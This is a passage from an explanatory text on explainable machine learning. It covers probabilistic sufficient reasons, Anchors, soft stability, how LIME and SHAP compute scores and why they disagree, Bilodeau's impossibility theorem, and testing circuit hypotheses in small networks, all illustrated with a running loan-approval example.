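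Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, later identified manageable cases among decision trees, decision lists and decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules. Finding a smallest probabilistic reason is hard in general for all three, but the running time grows exponentially only with the number of rules or, for a tree, with the number of end points that give the rarer of the two answers. The search is therefore manageable even with many features if there are few rules, as in the four-line list for predicting new charges in Florida.

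A decision tree can be easier to explain than a list or set of rules, even though the rules look simpler. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) considers the related task of finding which features someone would have to change to reverse a decision. This takes polynomial time for trees but is intractable in general for decision lists and sets.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) put these problems into one framework and found a sharp contrast between explaining one decision and explaining the whole model. They define a global reason as a set of features, without particular values, whose coverage probability is high enough on average over all inputs. They prove that adding a feature never lowers this average.

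The model with defaults and guarantors shows how this can be true even when a single applicant's probability falls. Two random applicants get the same decision with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If they must match on past defaults, the probability is 1 for those without a default and 0.5 for those with one, for an average of 0.75. If they must match on both features, it is 1. Knowing whether applicants have defaulted therefore makes decisions more predictable over the whole population, even though it made our applicant's approval less predictable.

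Because the average never falls, removing one feature at a time always leads to a minimal global reason. Bassan and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset supplies the inputs. Finding a minimal reason for a single decision, which is what an applicant wants, remains NP-hard for networks even with a fixed dataset. Global reasons may also be long, and the only exact one for the lender's model contains all five features. The practical use of global reasons is at an early stage. Yang (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, describes earlier work on them as purely theoretical and sets out to test methods on trees and circuit-based models.

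### Anchors

The best-known practical method searches for a good reason rather than the best possible one. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced this method, which is designed to work on any model that can be run, without access to its internals. An anchor is an if-then rule that matches the input and has a coverage probability of at least a chosen threshold, usually 0.95. For example, when a model classified the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

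Ribeiro and colleagues call the coverage probability "precision". They use "coverage" for the share of all inputs that match the rule, called its reach here to avoid confusion. A rule with more conditions has a smaller reach, so they look for the rule with the largest reach among those that are precise enough.

The search starts with an empty rule and works as follows:

1. Extend each current rule by one more fact about the input, in every possible way.
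2. Estimate the precision of the new rules by running the model on random inputs that match them.
3. Keep the ten most precise rules.
4. If any of them is precise enough, record the one with the longest reach.
5. Repeat, ignoring rules whose reach is no longer than that of the best one found.

For the lender's model, with each condition met half the time, a rule with no conditions has a precision of 0.5. Precision rises to 0.688 with one condition, 0.875 with two and 1 with three. At a precision threshold of 0.95, the method should therefore return a rule with three conditions, which applies to an eighth of all inputs. At 0.85, it should return a rule with two, which applies to a quarter.

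Step 2 takes most of the time. A few runs are enough to dismiss a bad rule, so the method varies the number of runs per rule, using an algorithm designed for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In the simplest version, it keeps a range of plausible values for each rule's precision, and repeatedly tests the rule that looks best and the one that could still turn out to be better. It stops comparing them when the second rule's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit. Without that tolerance, the comparison might never end if the rules were equally good, as with the five one-condition rules for the lender. The method then keeps testing a promising rule until the results show with enough confidence whether its precision is above or below the threshold. More runs can raise that confidence but do not raise the rule's precision. Ribeiro and colleagues required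 95 per cent confidence.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three kinds of model, using data on incomes, rearrests and loans. They applied each rule to new cases that matched it and checked whether the model gave the predicted output. Average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent, and was slightly below the threshold in two of the nine combinations of model and dataset. When they applied explanations from LIME, which gives attribution scores, to every new case, the resulting predictions of the model's output were right only 66 to 81 per cent of the time. But even in the best combination, an anchor applied to an average of only 28.6 per cent of new cases, and for a neural network that predicted rearrests, the average was 1.1 per cent.

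They also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what models would do, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After one explanation of a model that predicted incomes, students who saw an anchor were right every time they answered, compared with 68 per cent of the time for those who saw a LIME explanation. The anchor group also took less than half as long per prediction, but answered only 43 per cent of the questions, compared with 89 per cent for the LIME group. The LIME group therefore answered more questions correctly, roughly 61 per cent of the total, but also got many wrong. Anchors helped the students recognise when an explanation did not apply. After a second explanation, though, the anchor group's accuracy on incomes fell to 87 per cent, slightly below the LIME group's 90 per cent.

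Anchors become long when a decision is close. One model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his country, race, age and occupation. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction, so no short anchor existed. In tests on 100 inputs, *ReasonX* (2026) found that raising the precision threshold for Anchors also made the rules longer, and they applied to fewer inputs.

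The results also depend on how the method generates random inputs. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the values the rule refers to and took the rest of the row from a real record. For photographs, they kept some regions and covered the rest with another picture. A network that recognised a beagle from parts of the dog was still over 90 per cent confident when the rest of the picture placed the dog underwater or gave it a human body. This reveals something about the network, but the anchor's precision was measured on pictures unlike real photographs.

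Software can also change the goal. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default program for text looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough instead of the one that applies to the most inputs, because calculating how widely a rule applies can take a lot of computation.

Anchors is slow on large models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) used it to explain how Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classified film reviews as positive or negative. One explanation took 513 seconds on average. They reduced this to 59 seconds by storing general rules from earlier inputs and adapting them to similar ones. The average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and the share of inputs it applied to fell from 10 to 9 per cent. They also reported setting the allowed chance of error to 0.6, which by their definition requires only 40 per cent confidence that a rule meets the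 threshold, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues required 95 per cent.

### Soft stability

Many explanations of images highlight the parts with the highest attribution scores, without any claim that those parts are sufficient. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, propose testing such explanations by blanking out everything except the highlighted parts, recording the model's output, and checking whether it changes as a few more parts are revealed. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the highlighted parts alone, but its output changed to "coral reef" when they revealed three more small patches of the photograph.

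An explanation is hard stable at radius *r* if revealing up to *r* further features never changes the output. The stability rate, which measures soft stability, is the share of such additions that leave the output unchanged. Explanations that look alike can have different stability rates. The research blog DebugML shows a photograph for which LIME and another scoring method, SHAP, highlight similar sets of patches, but the stability rate at radius 2 is 0.37 for LIME's set and 0.76 for SHAP's.

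Checking every addition is rarely practical. Jin and colleagues divide each picture into 196 patches and highlight a quarter of them, which leaves 147. There are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of those. Instead of trying them all, they draw *N* additions at random and calculate the share that leave the output unchanged. To be within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ (where δ is now the allowed chance of error), they need

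*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 samples. The formula does not depend on the number of features, so 738 samples are enough for a small picture or a long document. Halving the error to 0.025 requires about four times as many. An analyst could use the same method to estimate the lender's figure of 7/8 without seeing the rule.

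A weaker claim needs fewer samples. If the output stays the same in all of ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) random additions, then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of all additions would change it. When δ and ε are both 0.05, this takes 59 samples. Passing this test does not prove that the explanation is hard stable, because 59 random additions could easily miss a rare exception.

Jin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing features, including random choice, on 2,000 photographs and a large set of tweets. For image models, LIME and SHAP produced more stable explanations than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than random choice. The differences were much less clear for a language model. An earlier method could guarantee hard stability, but only for a modified model that averages its outputs over many partly blanked copies of the input. At one common setting, it could guarantee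 stability for at most two added features, and the modified model was less accurate. Sampling gave useful guarantees when more features were added, and it worked on the original model.

A high stability rate does not mean that an explanation gives a sufficient reason. The test compares the model's output before and after adding features to the explanation, with the other features blanked out each time. Suppose an analyst treats a blank as a failed condition and "explains" the approval of the applicant who meets all five conditions by highlighting nothing. The lender's model refuses her when all five conditions are blank, and still refuses her after the analyst reveals any one or two of them. The empty explanation is therefore perfectly stable at radius 2, although the model approved her original application. The test is informative only for explanations that reproduce the original decision.

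### Whether high stakes call for exact reasons

The main argument for exact reasons is that inexact ones fail for real people. If 10,000 applicants match the two-fact reason in Koriche and colleagues' example, which has a 2 per cent error, the lender refuses about 200 of them. Each could point out that someone else's approval letter listed facts that were also true of her and said they were sufficient for approval. Subercaseaux and colleagues accept a version of this concern. They think a customer would hardly care whether a reason holds for 95 per cent of applicants or 94.9997 per cent, but that a company which promises 95 per cent should not go below it, because that would be misleading and could cause legal trouble.

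Probabilistic reasons can also contradict each other. An applicant might have a regular income, low debts and a settled address, but also missed payments and no savings. If each condition left open is met half the time, her income and low debts are a reason for approval with a coverage probability of 7/8, and her missed payments and lack of savings are a reason for refusal with the same probability. Both reasons apply to her, and only the full rule shows that the lender approves her. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors can conflict, though they consider it unlikely, and suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the threshold. Exact reasons for opposite decisions can never apply to the same person, because the model gives each person only one decision. They also remain valid when the population changes, whereas the coverage probability of the reason for approval could fall from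 7/8 to 0.488 in a recession, even if the model stays the same.

Those who prefer probabilistic reasons can reply that an exact reason is useless if nobody can read it or calculate it. A list of 251 facts gives an applicant almost no idea of what mattered, and many of those facts may be needed only to cover combinations of features that never occur. An exact reason for classifying a photograph would have to hold for any values of the remaining pixels, including pure noise, so it might have to include most of the picture.

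This reply is convincing for photographs but less so for loans. A figure of 98 per cent does not show who the other 2 per cent are, and they may all belong to one group. In the lender's case, the exceptions to the two-fact reason are exactly the applicants with missed payments, no savings and a new address. A lender who knows this can give the reason as "a regular income, low debts and at least one of the other three conditions", which is exact and no harder to understand than a percentage.

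Similarly, "the first feature and any 250 of the others" describes briefly and exactly when the 1,000-feature model outputs yes. The formal definition excludes both statements because it allows only a list of particular facts. Exact reasons are therefore long partly because of the form researchers have chosen for them. But an analyst can write statements like these only after finding the pattern in the exceptions, which is easy with a readable rule and may be impossible with a large network. Yu and colleagues advise that in high-stakes settings, explanations of black boxes should not replace an interpretable model where one is feasible.

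## Error and disagreement in feature scores

An attribution method gives every feature a number, whereas a sufficient reason names only a few facts. The two best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, can give different numbers for the same decision, and either one can give different numbers from one run to the next.

### How LIME calculates its scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME two years before they published Anchors. The idea is that a complicated function may be nearly linear close to one particular input. LIME works in five steps:

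1. Describe the input by simple parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a document or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the copies. Its coefficients are the scores.

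The linear model *g* is the one that makes this sum as small as possible, where *f* is the original model and *z* is a copy:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The weight π(*z*) equals e^(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is a value the user chooses. LIME's surrogate therefore approximates the model only near one input.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. This fault in the data was visible from the scores but not from the accuracy figure.

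In the loan example, an analyst could run the model on all 32 combinations of answers and measure *D*² as the number of answers that differ from those of the applicant, who meets all five conditions. If every combination has the same weight, each condition scores 0.375, because the model approves 11 of the 16 combinations that meet it and 5 of the 16 that don't. If each changed answer cuts a combination's weight to a quarter, the score falls to about 0.15. If only the closest combinations count, it falls almost to 0, since the model still approves the applicant after any one or two changes. The score therefore depends on the analyst's choice of σ, and no value of σ is correct for every purpose.

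### How SHAP calculates its scores

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output.

Suppose someone knows nothing about an applicant and then learns her answers one at a time. The expected output changes with each answer, and the size of the change depends on what that person already knew. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

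φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *n* is the number of features. The value *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

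If other applicants meet each condition half the time, the expected output for the loan applicant starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.6875 after one answer, 0.875 after two and 1 after three, and then stays at 1. Her savings contribute 0.1875 if they come first or second, 0.125 if they come third, and nothing if they come fourth or fifth. Averaging over the five positions gives her savings a score of 0.1. The other four conditions also score 0.1, so the five scores add up to the whole rise from 0.5 to 1.

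She would still be approved if any single answer changed to no, so each condition scores 0 by that simpler measure. All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things.

| Calculation | Score of each condition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Change one answer and rerun the model | 0 | Would the model have refused her if she had failed only this condition? |
| Shapley value, compared with applicants who meet each condition half the time | 0.1 | What is this condition's share of the gap between the average approval rate and her approval? |
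| Shapley value, compared with someone who fails every condition | 0.2 | What is its share of the gap between that person's refusal and her approval? |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.375 | How much higher is the approval rate among combinations that meet this condition? |

The first row shows that without her savings the applicant would have had no chance of refusal, but she could easily take "savings: 0.1" to mean that the chance would have been 10 per cent.

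Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given *v*, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A missing feature must score 0. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. LIME's scores can violate the first property. With equal weights, its linear model gives the loan applicant an output of 1.44, although the real output is 1.

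For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. In the formula for predicting mathematics grades, a Portuguese grade of 15 gets a score of 0.77 × (15 − 12.55), or about 1.89, which is how far the prediction lies above the average. Most models have no such shortcut, and 20 features can form more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of sets, using the same kind of regression as LIME with different weights. It gives sets that keep only one feature the same weight as sets that leave out only one, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original.

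### Sampling error

A score estimated by sampling has statistical error. To estimate the score for savings, an analyst could repeatedly draw a random order and a random comparison applicant, and check whether adding the savings turns a refusal into an approval. This happens in 10 per cent of draws. With 100 draws, about 95 per cent of estimates would lie between 0.04 and 0.16, and with 10,000 draws, between 0.094 and 0.106.

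Although Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this kind of noise, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* that its robustness depends on the case. They made artificial data with eight features, in which a known decision tree divided the inputs into six groups and three features determined the answer within each group. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the data, then ran LIME 100 times on one input from each group and recorded the top three features each time. Different runs sometimes picked different features for the same input.

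The runs also shared an error that repetition could not reveal. In several groups, LIME mostly picked the features that divided the data into groups and missed the ones that mattered within the group. By default, LIME drew its copies from too wide an area. When Zhang and colleagues made the area ten times narrower for one input, LIME found the three correct features.

Zhang and colleagues got stable results from a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. They called these explanations trustworthy and thought COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. But stable scores only show that the sampling error was small, and these scores describe the random forest, which, like ProPublica's regression, is an imitation of COMPAS.

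*Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, presents two methods that attach a margin of error to each score. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP treat the model's output for each altered copy of the input as a linear function of the features plus a random error, and assume larger errors for copies with less weight. Bayes' rule then gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. If the assumptions hold, a 95 per cent credible interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value.

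In a test of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, intervals calculated from 100 altered copies of the input contained the "true" score between 91.4 and 97.2 per cent of the time for BayesLIME, and between 87.9 and 98.4 per cent for BayesSHAP, depending on the data. The "true" score was the same method's result with 10,000 copies. The interval therefore estimates how far a short run may be from a long run of the same method, and a narrow interval does not mean that the score answers the user's question.

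Slack and colleagues also use an error term, which captures part of what the interval omits. As the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about each score shrinks to zero, but the error term approaches the amount by which the best linear model differs from the original. For the loan applicant, the uncertainty about each condition's score of 0.375 would disappear under BayesLIME with equal weights, but the linear model would still give an impossible output of 1.44.

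A good fit also does not guarantee that feature scores are reliable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how LIME and SHAP scores respond to grouping numerical features into ranges. It first measures how much the scores vary from run to run, to distinguish real changes from noise. LIME's scores changed between conditions while the fit of its linear model stayed almost constant. Reporting that fit to users as a sign of faithfulness, as Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested, would therefore not have alerted them to the change.

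Another source of sampling error in SHAP is the set of comparison records it uses to stand in for unknown features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the calculation with five random draws of 100 comparison records, on datasets of 392 to 45,960 people. Disagreement from the method itself was greater on the larger datasets, while disagreement between models was generally greater on the smaller ones.

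Analysts can rank a model's features by averaging scores over many people, but those people are a sample too, so the averages are uncertain. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals for such averages. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the software packages shapr and xplainfi, which calculate average scores while accounting for relationships between features, do not yet provide confidence intervals with an established rate of containing the true value.

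### Disagreement between methods

More samples bring each method closer to its own answer, but the answers can differ between methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores were not comparable between methods. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

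Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. If one method ranks income, debts and savings highest, in that order, and another ranks debts, income and address, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. Two more measures require the signs to match as well. The last two compare the order of any features the user selects, one by a standard rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs that both methods put in the same order.

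They then compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. The simplest of the four uses the gradient alone. Gradient × Input multiplies it by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's real and reference values.

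For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP when both scored patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

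Sampling error cannot explain these results. The COMPAS data had only seven features, so Krishna and colleagues could calculate the Shapley values from all 128 subsets of features. They ran the other sampling methods on the tabular data until more samples made no significant difference.

In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Participants who gave reasons often cited the theory behind a method or how recent it was, or said that one explanation matched their intuition. Someone who chooses by intuition will tend to reject an explanation that could have revealed a surprising fault. The paper also reports that 86 per cent of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules or not at all, but this figure is based on only 14 people.

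Many of these disagreements are like the one between 0 and 0.1 in the loan example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if they use the same reference inputs and the same rule for replacing unknown features. Otherwise the methods calculate different quantities, and "it would be strange if they agreed". The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The comparison of single pixels with patches would fail that check.

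*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to two choices: how a method replaces the features it hides, and how it divides effects that depend on several features together. When features are correlated, the first choice can cause disagreement even if the model only adds up the effects of its features. These choices also cause disagreement within one method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites earlier work in which analysts slid a grey square over a picture to see which parts mattered. The highlighted area shifted when they changed the square's size.

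A third kind of disagreement comes from differences between models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP scores for pairs of models that made the same predictions. Across 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the scores was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. Scores for tree-based models mostly agreed with one another, but much less with those for linear models. For example, two models might both rate a defendant as high-risk, with the scores attributing the rating mainly to prior convictions for one model and mainly to age for the other.

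Both sets of scores could be faithful, since two models can give the same yes-or-no answers while relying on different features. This is more likely when features are correlated, because a model can use one in place of another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the order of 23 per cent of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. As with the Florida rule lists, this variation weakens conclusions about the world, but not a lender's account of the one model it uses.

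### What Bilodeau's theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a feature's score to infer how the feature affects the output can be no better than guessing. People often make such inferences, reading a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. The paper cites a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to show that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

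The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference inputs. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose two models use only income, both give an applicant a 0.6 probability of approval, and both give reference applicants an average of 0.5. Completeness then requires income to score +0.1 in both. But near the applicant's income, the probability may rise with income in one model and fall in the other. The score compares her with people whose incomes may be far from hers, so it doesn't show what would happen if she earned slightly more, which is what she wants to know. The proof for several features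 likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the score reaches any chosen value.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of tests. A test takes a feature's score and decides between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects the second behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports the first. Both figures are for the least favourable model. For every test that uses only the score of a complete and linear method,

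specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary over an interval around the input and that some reference inputs lie outside the part of the interval that the question is about. Second, it assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple surfaces made of flat pieces elsewhere, as it is for neural networks of moderate size. The lender's yes-or-no conditions do not meet the first assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values.

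A worst-case theorem does not show whether the problem occurs in real models, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether feature scores could reveal if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

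Some questions remain answerable. If the model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour correctly. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, an analyst can simply run the model on altered inputs. If the output never changes faster than a known rate *L*, and the analyst wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ, then *n* random runs will find it with a probability of

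1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that does not exist. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a 92 per cent chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially when several features may act together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

The theorem shows that, for rich models, a Shapley value is not enough by itself to answer the questions people most often ask. It does not show that the value is wrong, and the loan applicant's savings do have a 0.1 share of the gap. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that standard scores can also fail on very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proves a more encouraging result for scores given to groups of features.

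### Scores as statistics

Bordt and colleagues focus their comparison with statistics on the gap between a number and its meaning. They define an explanation method as a statistic of a function, meaning a rule that takes a model, a distribution of inputs and one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. A statistic has an interpretation only if it captures an ordinary idea and the connection is clear. By this definition, SHAP scores are statistics whether or not they explain anything.

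One way to argue that a formula captures an idea is to point to convergence, where several independent attempts at a definition turn out to be equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with the idea of a computable function. Attribution methods, by contrast, are all presented as measures of which features are important but give different answers, so they cannot all capture the same idea.

The other is derivation, which starts from properties that any good definition must have and proves that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee's theorem seems to do this, but it assumes that scores should divide up the output, and an applicant who asks what mattered may not want a division. The theorem also doesn't determine which applicants to use for comparison, and changing that choice moved the loan scores from 0.1 to 0.2.

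Bordt and colleagues recommend asking which specific questions a method can answer. In their view, anchors can answer such questions, and so can counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would reverse the decision. Like Krishnan, they would measure fairness directly instead of inferring it from an explanation. On this account, most disagreements between methods arise because the methods measure different things, just as the mean and median income of a town differ. It is therefore a mistake to report a score as "importance" without saying what it measures.

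That advice is sound but leaves some doubt, because even when the question is clear, an analyst may be unable to check the answer directly and may have to rely on several imperfect methods.

### When agreement is evidence

Scientists often have more confidence in a result when several methods with different weaknesses all lead to it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, similarly argue that an explanation deserves trust only if different methods with the same goal produce it and those methods also produce different explanations for clearly different cases.

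Methods can all agree and still be wrong, so each method should also be checked on its own. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Many saliency maps fail the second requirement. Researchers found that maps for trained networks looked very similar to maps for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. If two such maps agree, it may be because both show the outlines in the photograph.

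The proposal is conceptual. Schuster and Boge cite cases in which failing these requirements revealed a bad explanation, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting them correlates with correctness.

Agreement between methods supports an explanation to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if it were wrong. The more the methods have in common, the less likely they are to disagree. Krishna and colleagues found consistently strong agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. In each pair, one method is close to an averaged version of the other, so their agreement adds little support.

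LIME and Kernel SHAP are also closely related, since both fit a linear model to altered copies of an input. These copies may look unlike any real input, which is a weakness someone can exploit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites work showing that a dishonest developer can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. For instance, the model could discriminate against real applicants but behave fairly whenever its input looks artificial, so both methods would make it appear fair.

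*XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the structure of tree-based models. On a set of German loan records, all three gave similar patterns for several features, including the length and size of the loan. *XALIGN* treats this as a practical sign that the result is not an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the pattern is correct or causal. Agreement between the two versions of SHAP is mainly a check on sampling error, because both are designed to compute Shapley values.

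Feature scores can also agree because the scoring method misses differences between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to many models of similar accuracy. With SHAP, the top feature differed between models in 10 to 12 per cent of cases, but with LIME it almost never did. The models may really have shared a top feature, or LIME's linear approximations may have hidden the differences between them.

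Some agreement is due to chance. When Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven COMPAS features, any two lists had to share at least three. Two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of models that detect poultry disease from sound, recommends testing whether agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It also warns that several methods or models can give high scores to a constant background noise. If the models use the noise, those scores are faithful, but it would be a mistake to treat the noise as a sign of disease.

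In the loan example, LIME with equal weights and SHAP both give the applicant's savings a positive score, and both rank all five conditions equally. Although the two methods agree completely, she could still misread both scores as a sign that losing her savings would have put her approval at risk.

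## Several internal accounts that fit the same evidence

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who study circuits try to work out what happens in between, and they can test their ideas by changing the network's internal values.

### Proposing a mechanism and testing it

Researchers usually start by looking for internal features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something people can name, such as the state of Texas. They then trace a circuit that connects some of those features to the output. Finally, they intervene by running the network again with some internal values removed, or replaced with values from a different input, and check whether the output changes as their account predicts.

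Suppose the lender's program is a small network that might either count conditions or check them in trios. In the counting network, one internal neuron holds the number of conditions an applicant meets, and an output neuron approves if that number is at least 3. The trio network has ten internal neurons, one for each trio of conditions. Each neuron is 1 if the applicant meets all three conditions in its trio and 0 otherwise, and the output neuron approves if any of the ten is 1.

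Ordinary decisions cannot show whether the lender has the counting network or the trio network, however many are collected, but an analyst who suspects the counting network can test the idea on two applicants. The first meets all five conditions, so the neuron thought to hold the count should have the value 5. The second meets only two, so for her the value should be 2. The analyst runs the network on the first applicant again but overwrites the 5 with the 2. If the account is right, the network now refuses her. In the trio network, overwriting any single neuron would not change the decision, because the other nine would still have the value 1.

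The trio network is harder to analyse. If the analyst removes any one neuron by setting it to 0, the network still approves her, so no neuron appears to matter. The network also approves her if the analyst keeps only one neuron, whichever it is. Any of the 1,023 non-empty sets of the ten neurons therefore reproduces her approval. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and each would have been enough. But only the full set gives the right decision for every applicant, since someone who meets exactly three conditions activates just one neuron. The number of circuits that fit therefore depends on whether the analyst is explaining one decision or the model's behaviour as a whole.

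Even in the counting network, a passed test leaves some doubt about what the neuron records. The swap would also have led to a refusal if the neuron recorded only whether the applicant met at least three conditions. Neurons in trained networks hold unlabelled numbers, so to tell these possibilities apart, the analyst would have to compare the neuron's activity for people who meet three, four and five conditions.

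Passing a test should raise an analyst's credence in an account more when a wrong account would be less likely to pass. Suppose the credence is 50 per cent before the test, and a correct account is certain to pass. Bayes' rule then raises the credence to 91 per cent if a wrong account would pass one time in ten, but only to 53 per cent if it would pass nine times in ten. If two accounts predict the same result for every test, passing those tests cannot make one more likely relative to the other. The number of rival accounts that pass the tests researchers normally use therefore matters a great deal.

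### Searching small networks completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to try every circuit, or nearly every one. Most of the networks learned a single logical operation on two yes-or-no inputs, such as XOR, which outputs yes if exactly one input is yes. A network can compute XOR in many ways, for example by checking that at least one input is yes and that the inputs are not both yes.

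The researchers used two common strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they deleted parts of the network and kept every circuit that still gave the right answers by itself. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read every neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activity. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a formula and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each candidate by running the network on one input, swapping in the neurons' values from a second input, and checking whether the output matched what the formula would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two match, and the researchers accepted only a perfect score.

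One XOR network with two middle layers of three neurons contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. Each circuit could be interpreted in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 accounts in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, the researchers tried only two formulas on this network. Both fitted, and together they could be matched to its neurons in 159 ways.

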